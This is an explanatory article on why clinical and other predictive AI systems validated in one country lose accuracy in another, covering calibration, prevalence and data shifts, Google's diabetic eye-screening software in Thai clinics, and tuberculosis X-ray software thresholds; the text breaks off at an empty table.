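# Why AI systems validated in one country underperform or cause harm in another

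## What validation shows, and why the result may not hold in another country

A predictive AI system takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, a loan application or a speech recording, and returns a score, a label or an answer. Before release, its developers normally validate the finished system by measuring its performance on cases that were not used to build it. The result describes performance for the people, machines and working habits behind those cases. The degree to which it also holds in another setting is called external validity.

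Companies sell the same AI software in many countries. A clinic can install a program whose developers collected every training image abroad, and lenders, farm-advice services and phone companies can also use systems developed elsewhere. Some systems stay accurate in a new country, but others miss disease, misjudge borrowers or mishear speakers far more often than their test results suggested. Much of the vocabulary for this loss of accuracy comes from medicine, where researchers have tested many prediction models outside the hospitals that developed them.

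### How developers build and test a system

Developers start with records whose answers they already know, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis or old loans with their repayment history. They adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual split of the records into a training set for fitting the parameters, a tuning set (which engineers, confusingly, call the "validation set") for guiding choices during development, and a hold-out test set for measuring the final model's performance.

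Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. A good result shows that the model has learned more than the quirks of its training records, but not how it will perform in other places. A random split produces two sets from the same hospitals, scanners and years. Developers often describe the two sets as independent, but *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls that label a misnomer.

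External validation uses data from another hospital, a later period, or another country. For a buyer, the most useful version is local validation, which uses cases from the place where the system will be used. Either kind can rely on stored records. For example, a researcher can run the software on old images and compare its output with the recorded diagnoses.

Observing the system in use means following how staff capture the inputs under working conditions, read the output and decide whether to act on it. Researchers must then establish what condition each patient had, because new patients arrive without a confirmed diagnosis. For that reason, Castro and colleagues describe performance after deployment as difficult or even impossible to assess.

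None of these tests settles the question permanently. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so a single outside test shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. They still want more such tests, including a local one before any hospital adopts a model. *From bedside to bench*, a more recent paper on clinical AI, also argues that no tool can ever count as fully validated.

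### What the usual measures mean

Suppose a system scores each patient's chance of having a disease from 0 to 100. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output triggers action, such as a referral. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

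The AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because only the order of the scores matters, the AUC would stay the same if a software update halved every score, but a clinic with a fixed threshold would catch far fewer patients.

Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the disease. Calibration can worsen even when the AUC does not. Van Calster and colleagues cite the record of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period,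 the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the model was increasingly overestimating risk.

Moving a model to another country can make its risk estimates inaccurate, as the passage of time did with EuroSCORE. Collins and colleagues describe a British test of the Framingham score, an American estimate of heart-disease risk that British guidance recommended at the time. The score overpredicted risk in men of all ages and brought no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Van Calster and colleagues report that moving a model generally harms its calibration more than its ranking of patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that researchers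 nevertheless report ranking more often. The published figure is therefore often the one less likely to reveal a problem abroad.

### Why a flag means less where a condition is rare

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

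Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and let two clinics each screen 1,000 people with it.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 10 |
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 270 | 297 |
| All people flagged | 360 | 306 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | about 3% |

In both columns, the test flags 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy ones, so a flag triples the odds of illness. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99. The clinic where the disease is rarer sends 306 people for further tests to find nine cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the further tests cost and how many the clinic can do.

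The same effect appears in working hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the alert caught 60% of cases. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, and its positive predictive value there was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but the positive predictive value was higher, at 26%. Sepsis was about three times as common there, at 7.1% of encounters against 2.2% at MetroHealth.

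High prevalence can make a poor system look good. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a covid-19 screening model built on British hospital data at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam. Between 4% and 12% of the British patients had covid, compared with 65% and 75% of patients at the Vietnamese hospitals. At the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91% of infected patients and 86% of uninfected ones. Those rates imply a positive predictive value of about 76%, barely higher than the 75% of all patients there who had covid. The model's AUC was 0.58 and 0.52 at the two Vietnamese hospitals, against roughly 0.76 to 0.82 in Britain.

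### Three ways the data can shift

A predictive system estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each possible true answer Y given the input X. Using the system in another country can make this estimate less accurate in three ways.

In an *input shift*, the people, images or recordings differ between settings, but the same input still means the same thing. For example, a program trained to read handwritten numbers using samples only from people who write a plain 7 may misread the barred sevens found in much of Europe, even though they are still sevens. In the notation of *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. An input shift that comes purely from a different mix of people is fairly benign in theory. Castro and colleagues note that a good predictor then carries over directly, provided the training data already covered the variety found in the new place.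 Outside that range, its performance is not guaranteed.

In a *prevalence shift*, the condition is more or less common in the new setting. A cough with fever is more likely to be influenza during a winter epidemic than in July, although influenza causes the same symptoms at both times. P(Y) changes, while P(X|Y), the way the illness presents, stays the same. The probability of the condition for a given input also changes, and Bayes' rule gives the new value, as it did when 25% became 3% in the screening example. An engineer who knows the local prevalence, for example from an epidemiological survey, can correct for the shift.

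In a *relationship shift*, the same input predicts a different outcome, or calls for a different answer, for reasons other than prevalence. The date 04/05 means April 5 to an American reader and 4 May to a British one, and a program trained only on American dates will not learn the British reading, however many there are. Castro and colleagues describe two forms of this shift in medicine. Annotators at different health centres may grade the same image by different rules, or a disease may produce different changes in the body. Neither can be corrected without strong assumptions about what changed. For differences in grading, relabelling the data may be the practical solution.

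Relationship shifts often come from a variable that nobody recorded. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs an example by fitting a model to data from West Virginia, leaving out people's education, and applying it in Maryland, where education levels differ. People with similar records tended to have different outcomes in the two states, and the model performed worse in Maryland. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) treats relationship shifts as the typical problem with tabular data, whereas images mostly undergo input shifts because people label them consistently.

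That last assumption is unreliable for medical images. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on 52. Official definitions also vary. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its results differed substantially across three standard definitions of sepsis. If two countries identify cases differently, that difference may explain part of a model's apparent drop in performance. Moving a model to another country usually involves several shifts at once, and telling them apart requires specific methods.

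### Cameras, blood tests and the people who act on a score

Two further differences lie outside the data in the test file. One is how staff capture the inputs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When its testers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from the hospital's routines, which differ at other hospitals.

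Sometimes an input is missing. The sepsis alert gives no reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count result. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at the University of Michigan because this result was missing, so the accuracy figures for each health system cover only the remaining patients. In the covid study, the Vietnamese database lacked several of the British measurements. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a reduced version on the inputs recorded in both countries, and its AUC was about 5–10% lower than earlier versions', even on British patients.

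The other difference is what staff, patients or customers can do with the output. A correct flag for eye disease helps a patient who can reach a specialist and pay for treatment, and a correct diagnosis of a crop disease helps a farmer who can buy the remedy. Staff also need time to respond. The American hospitals would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would develop within the next 12 hours. Even with the same AUC, that workload may be manageable for a well-staffed ward but not for a single night nurse.

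Success can also spoil the numbers. If staff act on a warning and prevent the event, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

### What "another country" stands for

An AI system may perform differently in another country because equipment, population, language, law and practice differ, sometimes considerably even between countries that look alike. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* reports on a model, built on Dutch data, that predicts how long a child's transplanted kidney will last. The model's ten-year AUC was 0.77 on Dutch patients but 0.63 in Germany and 0.60 in France, although all three are rich, nearby countries with advanced hospitals.

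Hospitals within one country can differ as much as hospitals in different countries. The four American health systems needed sepsis thresholds from 14 to 37 to reach the same sensitivity, even though each had first tuned the model on its own past patients. In the covid study, a threshold meant to give 85% sensitivity gave between 69% and 84% at the British hospitals. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, a study of dialysis patients, reports AUCs from 0.46 to 0.79 when the model was tested on each of four centres in turn after being trained on the others. Each centre had 100 patients or fewer, so chance accounts for some of that spread.

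The type of hospital may affect a model's performance more than the country does. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients better at the oncology centres.

Other models perform almost as well at new hospitals. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* covers 1,782 patients at four hospitals in the Bangladeshi capital. The AUC of its mortality model fell only from 0.769 to 0.753 when the researchers tested it on hospitals whose data they hadn't used to fit it. A British model of deterioration in covid patients, which Collins and colleagues discuss, scored between 0.75 and 0.77 in each of nine regions. Both models were tested within one city or one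 national health service, which probably helped keep their performance stable.

Internal test results don't show how much performance a model will lose on an outside population. In *Accuracy of Using Weight and Length in Children under 24 mo*, a review of models that predict childhood obesity, the AUC changed by no more than 0.04 in either direction in internal tests. On outside populations with very different demographics, the change ranged from a gain of 0.06 to a loss of 0.20, and the reviewers found it hard to anticipate. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports typical drops of nearly 0.05 to 0.1. Only a third of the studies it covered had run an outside test.

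### Where the evidence comes from

Most clinical AI research comes from a few countries. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* covers 7,314 clinical AI papers from 2019. Of their databases, 40.8% came from the United States and 13.7% from China.

Studies of AI in clinical use show a similar skew. *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 159 studies in which an AI system influenced patients' care. It reports that 74.0% were in high-income countries, 23.7% in upper-middle-income countries and 1.7% in lower-middle-income countries. One study, in Mozambique, was in a low-income country. Only ten of the 159 studies were international. The percentages fit a total of 173 better than 159, probably because each international study was counted once for each country.

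A newer review, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), has similar findings. It covers 171 studies of AI systems already in medical use, none from a low-income country. In their home setting, systems were right 82.9% of the time, against 77.3% for human practitioners on the same cases. In other cities or countries, systems were right 74.1% of the time and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop of almost nine points in the systems' accuracy is suggestive, but the averages come from different systems doing different tasks, so it does not measure how much accuracy any one system lost by moving.

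Regulators' files supply little of the missing information. For 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023, the files gave study locations for 18.4% and participants' demographics for 4.5%, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and 23 of those trials ran solely in the United States. They add that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales worldwide, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested the device.

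In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 radiology products on the European market. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier survey, 10.5% used data from more than one country and about 16% followed patients forward in time. Published results may also overstate how well models perform. Collins and colleagues suspect that favourable external tests are published more often than unfavourable ones, because developers have little reason to publicise a failure and journals prefer new models to new tests of old ones.

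## Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had better evidence behind it than most clinical AI. Researchers had tested it on patients in several countries, including on thousands of photographs from Thailand's screening programme. But when nurses in Thai clinics began using the software, it caused delays and unnecessary trips to specialists, mainly because it did not grade many of the photographs they took.

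The disease is diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. Treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness if doctors find the damage early enough. Screening staff photograph the retina and grade the picture on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Proliferative retinopathy means that fragile new vessels have started to grow. Staff also look for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Moderate retinopathy or worse normally leads to a referral. Severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy and macular oedema each count as sight-threatening disease.

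Thailand has few eye doctors for its number of diabetic patients. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, count 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the ophthalmologists practise in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013, aiming to reach at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region. By 2019 the programme had not reached half of them in any year.

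### Training and early tests

Google's researchers trained the software on more than 130,000 retinal photographs. According to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the photographs came from EyePACS, an American screening collection, and from three sets of images from Indian hospitals. In 2016 the researchers published results for 9,963 other photographs from the United States and 1,748 from France. The software performed about equally well on both sets. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, it caught 97.5% of the American cases that needed a referral and 96.1% of the French ones, with specificity of 93.4% and 93.9%.

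The version used in Thailand was more elaborate. An early draft of the Thai paper, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), describes a combination of ten neural networks that produced several outputs for each photograph, including a severity grade and a yes or no for macular oedema. The software also assessed whether the photograph was clear enough to grade. This assessment had its own threshold, so engineers could make the software stricter or more lenient about picture quality without changing how it detected disease.

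### The test on stored Thai photographs

For the Thai test, the researchers used 29,943 photographs from the screening programme's archives. The photographs covered 7,517 patients in all 13 of the country's health regions and came from cameras by six manufacturers. The researchers compared the software with each region's graders, who included ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. Retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States settled the disagreements.

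The main analysis covered 25,326 photographs that both the software and the local grader rated gradable. The software caught 97% of cases of moderate retinopathy or worse, compared with 74% for the local graders. Specificity was 96% for the software and 98% for the graders. Across the regions, the software's sensitivity ranged from 89% to 99%, while the graders' ranged from 41% to 91%. Of 398 photographs showing proliferative retinopathy, the software would have failed to refer 18, compared with 56 for the graders.

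These figures are somewhat too high because, where the software and the grader agreed, the researchers generally took the shared answer as correct, so a case that both had missed did not count as a miss. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had specialists check 5% of the agreed cases and extrapolated from the errors they found, the software's estimated sensitivity fell to 86% and the graders' to 61%. The software had still outperformed the staff whose work it was meant to take over, in a large local validation done before the trouble in the clinics began.

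However, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues excluded 4,595 photographs from the test, about 15% of the total, because the software, the grader or both had judged them ungradable. They also excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases. They warned that both exclusions might have inflated the results and needed attention before anyone deployed the software, particularly without human backup. They also called for research on how a picture-quality check would work in practice.

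According to the draft's supplementary figures, the software rejected 3,356 photographs (11%) for poor quality, including 1,765 that the local grader had been willing to read. Specialists reviewed 603 such photographs and agreed with the software on 547, so by their standard it was mostly right to reject them. But the local graders were used to working with photographs of that quality, and a stricter rule would change what happened to the patients.

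### What happened in the clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the software in use at 11 Thai clinics. Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, describes the fieldwork in more detail in a companion article, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months, the team regularly visited clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed nurses about their work and watched them screen patients.

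Before the clinics had the software, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, usually off-site. Most nurses felt they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues report that results came back one to two weeks later. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to ten weeks. The software was meant to give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

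The difficulties began with the nurses' photographs, many of which had blurs or dark areas. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which narrows in bright light, so part of the image can be in shadow if the room is not dark enough. Lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and some nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour.

A dark patch can hide a damaged vessel, so as a precaution the software's quality rule kept it from grading more than a fifth of the photographs, about twice the rate in the archive. Part of the difference may be because the researchers took archived photographs only from patients who had pictures from both 2015 and 2017, which left out anyone the clinics had failed to photograph in either year.

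Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph automatically received a referral to an ophthalmologist. The patient then had to go to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected photograph. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs, hoping the software would accept them.

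Slow internet connections added to the delays, because each photograph had to reach Google's servers before the software could grade it. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. Under the old system, a slow connection had not kept patients waiting, because nobody expected a result that day.

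In response, the team changed the rules partway through the study so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The new rules didn't require changes to the software, but they did require time from eye specialists, who were already scarce in Thailand.

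The software also helped when it accepted a photograph, because nurses could refer a patient with a positive result at once. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede told MIT Technology Review that the tool made the nurse "unstoppable". The harms the researchers documented were lost time and needless travel. They did not report that anyone had lost their sight because of the software, and the patients were under medical supervision throughout.

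This was an input shift, as described in the previous section. Damaged vessels looked the same in Thailand as in the American and Indian training images, but the Thai clinics produced more photographs that the software would not grade. The shift had more to do with the type of clinic than the country. The Hospitalist describes similar trouble in Philadelphia, where Temple University's health system tried AI eye screening in its primary care centres. Photographers there needed training and continued monitoring to avoid ungradable pictures.

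### The accuracy study

Beede's team did their fieldwork alongside a study of the software's accuracy in Thai clinics, apparently the one published as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The study ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. Unlike the archive test, it was prospective. The researchers enrolled patients as they came in for screening, and the software gave its recommendation immediately. Thai retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard.

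The researchers screened 7,940 patients and included 7,651 in the analysis. The table compares how accurately the software and the specialists identified sight-threatening disease, using the final judgement of a separate panel of retina specialists as the standard.

| | Software | Thai retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
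| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the software missed about 9 and the specialists about 15. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy and specificity were small enough to be.

The software performed about as well as specialists while frustrating nurses. Both findings can be correct because the two teams measured different things. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how long an image takes to upload, how long the patient waits for the result, or how far the patient then travels.

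The studies also treated ungradable photographs differently. The archive test excluded them, while the 2022 study included patients with such photographs in its referral total. That study referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Referring a patient whose photograph is unreadable is medically safe, since a doctor will examine the eye, but it can waste the patient's day, which was the problem that interested Beede and colleagues.

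In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the accuracy study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept that the software is accurate but say several of its supposed benefits are unproven. The study had not shown that an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend a referral, or that the software saves staff time. It also compared the software with retina specialists, but the Thai programme's existing graders are not specialists, so the software and those graders together might perform differently. Some patients might also have no access to treatment even after a correct referral.

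*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as a comparison group. That makes the benefit more plausible for Thailand, although attendance there will also depend on distance and cost. Evidence about patients' eyesight is scarcer. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a review from June 2026, notes that most research on AI eye screening still measures diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

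### How rejected photographs change the sensitivity

How ungradable photographs are handled can make a large difference, as a small example shows. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have sight-threatening disease. The software rejects the photographs of 20% of the people with the disease and 20% of those without it. On the rest, it has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

The system can then grade 80 of the 100 ill patients, and it flags 72 of them. It can grade 720 of the 900 healthy patients, and it wrongly flags 36. The other 200 people, 20 of them ill, get no result. If everyone flagged goes to hospital, the outcome depends on what happens to those 200.

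| What happens to the 200 people | Ill patients who reach a doctor | Effective sensitivity | Healthy people who make the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers leave them out of the calculation | 72 of 80 | 90% | 36 of 720 |
| All go to hospital | 92 of 100 | 92% | 216 of 900 |
| Half go to hospital | 82 of 100 | 82% | 126 of 900 |
| None go to hospital | 72 of 100 | 72% | 36 of 900 |

The software is the same in every row, with a published sensitivity of 90%. If all 200 people go to hospital, effective sensitivity rises slightly above that figure, but six times as many healthy people make the trip, and effective specificity drops from 95% to 76%. If none go, more than a quarter of the ill patients never reach a doctor.

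The example makes the favourable assumption that photographs of ill and healthy people are rejected equally often. In India, Brant and colleagues found that the software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. They suggest that clouding of the eye and pupils that do not open fully may explain the difference. If patients whose eyes are hard to photograph are also more likely to have advanced disease, the losses are larger. If the software rejected photographs from 30 of the 100 ill patients and none of those 30 went to hospital, effective sensitivity would be 63%.

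Loosening the quality rule would produce fewer rejections but more grades based on poor pictures. Having specialists review the rejected photographs, as the Thai team did, avoids that problem, but it is hard to predict how many trips it saves. In India, expert graders considered 13.1% of photographs ungradable for retinopathy, while the software considered 20.9% ungradable, which suggests that a specialist could grade perhaps a third of the rejected photographs. The share may be smaller in Thailand, where specialists upheld about nine in ten of the disputed rejections they examined from the archive. Better photographs would help under any rule. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a report that using handheld cameras without dilating the pupil reduces the proportion of gradable images by about 20%.

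### Approval and routine use

When the Thai fieldwork became public in 2020, the American FDA had not cleared the software. The software did have a CE mark, the mark of conformity with European product rules, and MIT Technology Review reported that this clearance also covered Thailand. Verily, a sister company of Google, had obtained the mark in 2018, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. The evidence from Thailand came from studies that Google and its Thai partners ran themselves.

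Routine use went furthest in India. Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large hospital group that had worked with Google on the early research, partnered with Google and Verily in 2018 to screen patients with the software. It has since screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. The partners checked its performance by drawing a random sample of photographs about every three months. Brant and colleagues, whose team included staff from all three organisations, report on 4,537 patients screened at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. They describe their study as the first large-scale monitoring study of any approved AI device for eye disease.

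On gradable photographs, the software had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four patients with advanced disease as moderate, which was too low but still enough for a referral. The reported rate of clinically important misses was therefore zero, but with only 146 severe or proliferative cases in the sample, the true rate could still be around 2%. The sample also included only photographs on which three expert graders had reached a consensus, which probably removed some difficult ones. For sight-threatening disease as a whole, including macular oedema, 3.7% of patients did not receive the referral they needed.

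In India, the software still rejected about a fifth of photographs, much as it had in Thailand. If the sample is typical, that would be around 125,000 of the first 600,000 patients. Brant and colleagues call ungradable images a significant burden on patients and health systems. The Indian sites had more ways to reduce that burden than the Thai clinics did at first. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, widened the pupil with eye drops. Ophthalmologists examined patients in person at the hospitals and reviewed cases by video or data link at the smaller vision centres. At the diabetes clinics, patients had only the photograph and the software's grade. The training data had also included Indian photographs, so the good results in Tamil Nadu partly reflect the software's training on similar images.

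Google has since handed much of the expansion to other companies. *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announced licences for Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. The companies aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. They still had to seek local regulatory approval, and Google was working with Thailand's Department of Medical Services, which runs the national screening programme, to introduce the software in public hospitals.

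*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the software had passed one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. That total does not measure how many people had an unreadable photograph or later reached a specialist. The Indian monitoring study measured how many had unreadable photographs in one state. Thailand's Department of Medical Services has registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that compares AI screening with screening by health workers.

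## Tuberculosis X-ray software and the threshold that has to be reset

In Thailand, Google's software graded disease accurately but rejected too many photographs. Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays can instead fail because of its threshold. Even if it ranks patients just as well in a new country, a threshold that caught nearly every case in the old country may miss a third of cases in the new one.

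Tuberculosis is a curable bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. Health services did not detect 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who fell ill with it in 2022 (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*). X-rays reveal more cases than questions about symptoms do, but countries with a lot of tuberculosis tend to have few radiologists. By May 2024, companies were selling 16 products that read the X-rays automatically.

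### From a chest X-ray to a sputum test

Each product is a neural network trained on chest X-rays. Given a new X-ray, it returns an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. A higher score means the image looks more like tuberculosis, but the score is not a probability. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a Ugandan screening programme in which only 2.9% of the people tested after their X-rays scored between 0.5 and 0.59 had tuberculosis.

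The programme picks a threshold, and staff ask anyone who scores above it for sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs. A laboratory then checks the sample with Xpert, a rapid genetic test, or tries to grow the bacteria in a culture. Lowering the threshold finds more cases but also produces more samples to test, and a laboratory short of machines or technicians soon falls behind.

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended this kind of software in 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts relied on independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. They compared each product's specificity with that of human readers, using the threshold that gave the product 90% sensitivity. The results overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference. The evaluators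 could find that threshold because they already knew who had tuberculosis, but a clinic starting to use the software doesn't know this.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond overall accuracy* that the recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. The recommendation also sets no universal threshold. The usual target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity comes from WHO's 2014 specifications for a triage test, which sorts patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. Screening covers people who have not sought care. Typically fewer than 5% of them have tuberculosis, compared with 10–20% of triage patients, and their disease is often at an earlier stage. WHO therefore warns that screening may require a different threshold to reach the same sensitivity.

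Later guidance has added products and targets but still sets no universal threshold. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), from the European HIV patients' group EATG, reports that WHO approved six products after an independent assessment by FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva. Two months later, WHO (2025) published new specifications for screening tests. Sung and colleagues give the minimum for a high-sensitivity test as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

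### Twelve products in South Africa

Qin and colleagues ran 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's national tuberculosis survey of 2017–2019. Their sample had 774 people, of whom 258 had tuberculosis confirmed by Xpert or culture. The developers had access beforehand to only four of the image files, for checking that the software ran, and the researchers left those four out of the sample.

| Product | AUC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
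|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.90 | 0.07 | 67.7% |
| Nexus | 0.90 | 0.48 | 67.1% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| Xvision | 0.86 | 0.11 | 58.6% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 61.3% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 3 (out of 100) | 55.7% |
| InferRead | 0.84–0.86 | 0.26 | 54.9% |
| Genki | 0.84–0.86 | 0.02 | 54.5% |
| TiSepX-TB | below 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.0% |
| XrayAME | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 36.9% |
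| RADIFY | below 0.80 | 0.02 | 32.5% |

RADIFY ranked last, although its maker is South African. Even at a threshold of 0.02, it detected only 82.6% of cases. No product reached both 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, but Lunit and Nexus came close enough that chance could explain the shortfall.

The threshold a product needs has little to do with how good the product is. Lunit and Nexus ranked patients equally well, but Lunit needed a threshold of 0.07 and Nexus 0.48. At 0.5, the midpoint that some manufacturers recommend, Nexus caught 89.1% of cases, while ChestEye and XrayAME each caught fewer than half. If a health ministry bought several products and gave them all the same threshold, the share of cases caught would vary with the product each clinic used.

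All these sensitivities are probably somewhat overestimated, because the survey did not take sputum from people who had no symptoms and a clear X-ray, and so missed any cases among them.

### A Vietnamese threshold in South Africa

Three of the products, in the same versions, had already undergone a similar test in Ho Chi Minh City. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) used X-rays from 1,032 people, 133 of whom had a positive Xpert result. The AUCs of the 12 products ranged from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.82. They also worked out the threshold at which each product would match an experienced doctor, who had caught 95.5% of the cases. Qin and colleagues then calculated how those thresholds would have performed in South Africa.

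| | CAD4TB | qXR | InferRead |
|---|---|---|---|
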